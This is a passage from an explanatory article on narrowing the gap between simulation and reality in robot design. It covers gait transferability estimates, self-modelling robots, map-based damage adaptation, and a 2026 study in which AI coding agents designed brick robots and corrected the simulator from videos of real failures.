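estimated mismatch = (Σ *mᵢ*/*dᵢ*²) / (Σ 1/*dᵢ*²),

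where *mᵢ* is the mismatch of a tested gait and *dᵢ* is how much the new gait differs from it. The researchers compared gaits by their simulated distance, the average height of the robot's centre and the robot's final heading. Suppose a new gait is 1 unit from a tested gait with a mismatch of 10 cm and 2 units from one with a mismatch of 90 cm. Its estimated mismatch is (10 + 22.5) / 1.25 = 26 cm.

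The program predicts the mismatch between simulation and reality, even though the experimenter cares about the real distance. To predict real distances from ten trials, it would more or less have to learn the laws of motion, whereas a crude rule can often identify gaits that won't transfer. For example, Mouret and colleagues mention simulated robots that leap unrealistically when they hit the ground, all of which could be identified by a limit on height. Under the transferability approach, one real trial of such a robot would count against every similar leaper in the population, even if nobody had found the bug.

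The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. They also did better on the real robot than gaits from any of the alternatives, which included 20 trials of evolution directly on the robot and ten steps of fine-tuning after a simulated search. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one solution found with the approach covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, or 92 per cent of its simulated distance. The winners of the ordinary search kept 32 per cent on average.

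The approach missed both the best gait in simulation and the best gait in reality, each of which covered about 1,500 mm. It avoids every gait that the simulator models badly, including any that would work better in reality than in simulation.

### Correcting the simulated body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson used physical trials to correct the simulation itself. Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints, and sensors for tilt and joint angle. Its control program started without information about how the eight limb segments were connected.

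The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program evolved 15 candidate models of the body to explain the recording. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and the robot performed it. If half the models predict a lean to the left and half a lean to the right, a single movement can rule out half of them. Bongard told Scientific American that this was "basically a rough analogue of natural selection". After 16 movements, the program evolved a walking gait using the best model, and the robot tried it.

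Each experiment took 16 physical movements and about 260,000 simulated tests of candidate models. The program found the correct layout of the body in 13 of 30 experiments. When it chose movements at random, it succeeded in seven or eight of 30, depending on the version. That difference could be due to chance, but the non-random movements also produced more accurate models, with an average error of 7.3 cm, compared with 9.6 and 9.7 cm for the random versions.

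The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program kept the layout it had already found and re-estimated the limb lengths. Its average error in the length of the damaged leg was 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for random movements. The program then evolved a new gait on the corrected model. According to Scientific American, the intact robot had thrown its body forward somewhat like an inchworm, while the damaged one hobbled.

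For the walking tests, the researchers used the best model from the experiment, out of 30, in which the competing models agreed most closely, so an average model might have done worse. They evolved 30 gaits on this model and ran each on the intact robot. The gaits clearly tended to move the robot forwards, but the distances differed from the predictions. The researchers suspected that the differences came from friction and from symmetrical postures in which the robot could tip either way.

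This method handles friction poorly. Tilt readings can reveal that half a leg is missing, but they contain much less information about how well a foot grips. A creature that exploited the simulated contact could keep its advantage even after the program had corrected every limb in the simulation.

### Choosing the next gait to try

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used real trials to decide which of many ready-made gaits a damaged robot should try next, without changing the simulator.

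Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers specified its gait. Before the robot was damaged, a program searched millions of simulated gaits and sorted them by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. It rounded each share to one of five values, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, and kept the fastest gait it found for each. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds. Building this map took a lot of computing, but the researchers had to do it only once for each robot design.

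When the robot slows down, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its real speed with an onboard camera. The program corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. After the first trial, the correction is roughly

new prediction = old prediction + *s* × (measured speed − predicted speed),

where *s* is 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 for gaits that are less and less like it.

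Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for a gait that leans heavily on a broken leg, but the robot reaches only 0.05 m/s. The predicted speed of a similar gait with *s* = 0.8 then drops from 0.28 to 0.08 m/s. The prediction for a very different gait with *s* = 0.1 drops only from 0.25 to about 0.23 m/s, so the robot will probably try that gait next. The program also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when a tested gait exceeds 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

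Cully and colleagues ran 240 of these experiments, 40 for each condition in the table. The hand-designed gait is a standard one in which three legs move at a time.

| Condition | Speed with the hand-designed gait | Median speed after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
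| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds. The hand-designed gait is easy to beat because it can't adapt. The same kind of trial-and-error search, run directly on the 36 numbers without the map, is a more informative comparison, and it found no working gait.

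If a group of similar gaits on the map owed their speed to a contact error, one disappointing physical trial would lower the predictions for the whole group, and the robot would then try gaits elsewhere on the map. But physical trials can't recover discarded gaits. The map keeps only the fastest simulated gait for each combination, so an exploit may have displaced a slower gait that would have worked on the real robot.

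| Method | What a physical trial updates | Physical trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability approach | The estimate of which gaits the simulator models well | About 10 | About 8,000 |
| Self-modelling | The simulated body | 16 | About 260,000 |
| Trial-and-error adaptation | The predicted speed of each stored gait, and so the next one to try | Typically 8 after damage | Millions, once per robot design |

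### When every trial needs a new body

These three projects each used one robot, so a trial took seconds. If evolution designs the body as well, researchers have to build a new robot for each trial, and few have done so. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) mentions the GOLEM robots, printed legged robots, and evolved designs that researchers assembled from living cells. All of these came from searches in a fixed simulator, so failures in the real world did not correct the simulator.

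Waiting until the end of a run to build any of the designs is risky. Van Diggelen warns that letting each new body learn in simulation can widen the reality gap and let unrealistic designs dominate the population long before anyone prints one.

Correcting the simulator is especially useful when bodies vary, because a more accurate value for friction applies to every body that touches the floor. An estimate of transferability helps only with designs that resemble a tested one.

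RoboBuilder, published in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to correct a simulator in this way while the bodies keep changing. Its designers were four AI coding agents instead of an evolving population. The agents ran the language models Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent wrote a list of parts, with their positions and connections, and a timed program of motor commands. The robots had no sensors to correct their course.

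The agents could use about 3,000 plastic pieces of 132 kinds, such as bricks, gears, wheels and motors. Their robots had to cross ten obstacles, including a ramp, a wall, a rope, a seesaw and a row of round bumps. Each obstacle had three levels of difficulty. An agent had 30 simulations to find a robot that passed. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add a part it designed for 3D printing.

### Fifteen passes and no crossings

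The first version of the simulator used MuJoCo, with friction, joint strength and motor power taken from published data or estimated. Fifteen early designs passed in this simulator, but when the researchers built them and ran them 44 times on the real courses, none got across. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart, gears disengaged and loads shifted.

Fifteen failures out of 15 are unlikely to be bad luck. Even if only 18 per cent of such designs could cross in reality, all 15 would fail about one time in 20.

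One of the agents, running Opus 5.5, then began correcting the simulator by asking the researchers for simple measurements of the parts. They tilted a course board until a plain brick slid at 23 degrees, which gives a friction coefficient of tan 23° = 0.42. They also hung beams from a pinned joint until it gave way. The joint held about 4.5 N mm, less than a fifth of the 24.5 N mm used in the simulator.

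Next, the agent compared videos of the failed robots with their simulations at matching moments. Some failures came from effects the simulator left out.

| What happened to the real robots | What the agent added to the simulator |
|---|---|
| The battery box came off on a steep ramp | Brick joints that release under too much load |
| The battery stack peeled off on the steps | Joints that come apart gradually |
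| The motor whined but the wheels never turned | Loosely built gears that slip |
| Cars teetered onto their free middle wheels over a gap | Friction on loaded axles |

The early designs could depend on joints of unlimited strength without any penalty, as a twitching swimmer could depend on free energy.

The researchers set some of the videos aside to check each change. The agent kept a change only if the simulator reproduced the outcomes used for fitting and remained accurate on the videos set aside. The final version of the simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 runs, including nine of the ten set aside. The nine-of-ten result slightly overstates how well it would predict new runs, because those ten were also used to decide which changes to keep.

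Robots designed after the refit provide a fairer test. The researchers built all 86 that counted as passes and gave each up to three tries.

| Level | Robots built | Robots that crossed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 (hardest) | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 86 | 57 | 66% |

Across the two easier levels, 49 of 67 robots crossed (73 per cent). The improvement from none to two thirds is too large to be due to chance, although the two groups contain different designs. The lower share at level 3 is unsurprising, because a robot that only just clears a high wall in simulation has little margin for error.

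### One design through the loop

Each failure at the two easier levels was reported back to the agent that had designed the robot. One robot, which the Opus 5.5 agent had designed with spoked wheels, failed on the bumps at the second level.

In simulation, the robot's spokes hooked over the bumps and carried it across. The researchers built the robot from the agent's parts list and ran the same motor program on the real course.

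The real robot's wheels spun against one of the ridges, and the robot did not move. The agent received the videos and the simulation, and had to record where they diverged and which part was responsible before it changed anything. The spinning showed that the wheels had power but lacked grip, because a motor that was too weak would have stalled.

The agent corrected the simulator by lowering the friction coefficient of hard plastic on the bumps from 0.387 to 0.30. With this change, plastic on a plain slope starts to slip at about 17 degrees instead of about 21. The rules allowed only small corrections, and an automatic check accepted a correction only if the old robot then failed in simulation as it had on video.

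With the lower friction, the agent needed a robot that relied less on grip. It chose "whegs", which are wheels reduced to a few leg-like spokes. It drove them with a worm gear, a screw that turns a cogwheel slowly and with great force. The new robot had to pass the normal test and then at least three of five simulations with altered conditions, such as different motor strengths. The researchers then built the robot, and it made the crossing.

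Across all four agents, one round of this loop reduced the failures at levels 1 and 2 from 18 to 5, so 62 of the 67 designs (93 per cent) had a version that crossed. One of the five remaining failures never got a redesign that passed in simulation, and the other four failed again on the course after being redesigned.

It isn't clear how much the corrected simulators contributed, because Nehme and colleagues didn't test the corrections separately. They think the gains came mainly from redesigning the robot after watching it fail. Their detailed results support this view, since only one of the four accepted corrections they describe, the one for the bumps, led to a robot that crossed. The other three concerned a tyre's grip on a glossy wall and the way wheels sit on a cord, and the redesigned robot failed after each of them.

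The acceptance rule may be part of the reason. Many changes can make a bad robot fail, and a video from one fixed camera can't always show which change is right. Each correction also only had to explain one failure, and nobody checked it against the other robots' videos. Transferability estimates and self-models at least had to fit all the physical trials run up to that point.

### What the percentages leave out

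A robot counted as a success if it crossed once in up to three tries. A robot that crosses half the time would pass that test seven times in eight. At levels 1 and 2, 68 per cent of the individual tries succeeded before any redesign, so some of the successful robots were unreliable. The 93 per cent figure also measures recovery on a course where the agent had already watched its robot fail. Nobody has measured how well the lessons carry over to a new obstacle.

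The researchers built only robots that had passed in simulation, so they can't say how many good designs the simulator rejected. It may have rejected some. In a separate task, each agent designed one robot for all ten obstacles, and two of the four robots crossed one more obstacle in reality than in the official simulated test.

They also didn't build the designs most likely to exploit the simulator. After each task, agents had 50 simulations to make a robot as light as possible and another 50 to make one as fast as possible. The typical agent's light designs had 52 to 70 per cent of the original mass, and its fast designs took 22 to 58 per cent of the original time. Optimising that hard leaves little margin for error, and a design can easily become light by relying on a joint that is slightly stronger in simulation than in reality. The 66 per cent therefore doesn't apply to these designs.

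It doesn't apply to evolved creatures either. The researchers did try a genetic algorithm on the same parts, but it passed no task in 30 simulations, which is only five generations with a population of six. They don't present it as the strongest possible search. With 300 simulations per run, random search and the genetic algorithm together passed three of 20 runs at the easiest level. Sims gave each of his runs 30,000 trials. A search that long might well find robots that cross, but it would also test the simulator's remaining errors far more thoroughly than an agent with 30 attempts, so the robots it selected could transfer less often.

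People assembled every robot by hand, at about 43 seconds per piece. A typical passing design had 114 pieces and took about 80 minutes to put together. The project produced 135 robots in an estimated 240 hours. The researchers built each design only once, so they couldn't tell whether a robot failed because of its design or because somebody had pushed a gear on too tightly. Building two copies of a few designs would have shown how much the assembly mattered.

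The refitted simulator's joint strengths and friction values are also specific to those bricks, tyres and course boards. The researchers acknowledge that other settings might fit the same videos equally well. An experimenter who evolves printed limbs could use the same procedure, but would have to measure the new materials.
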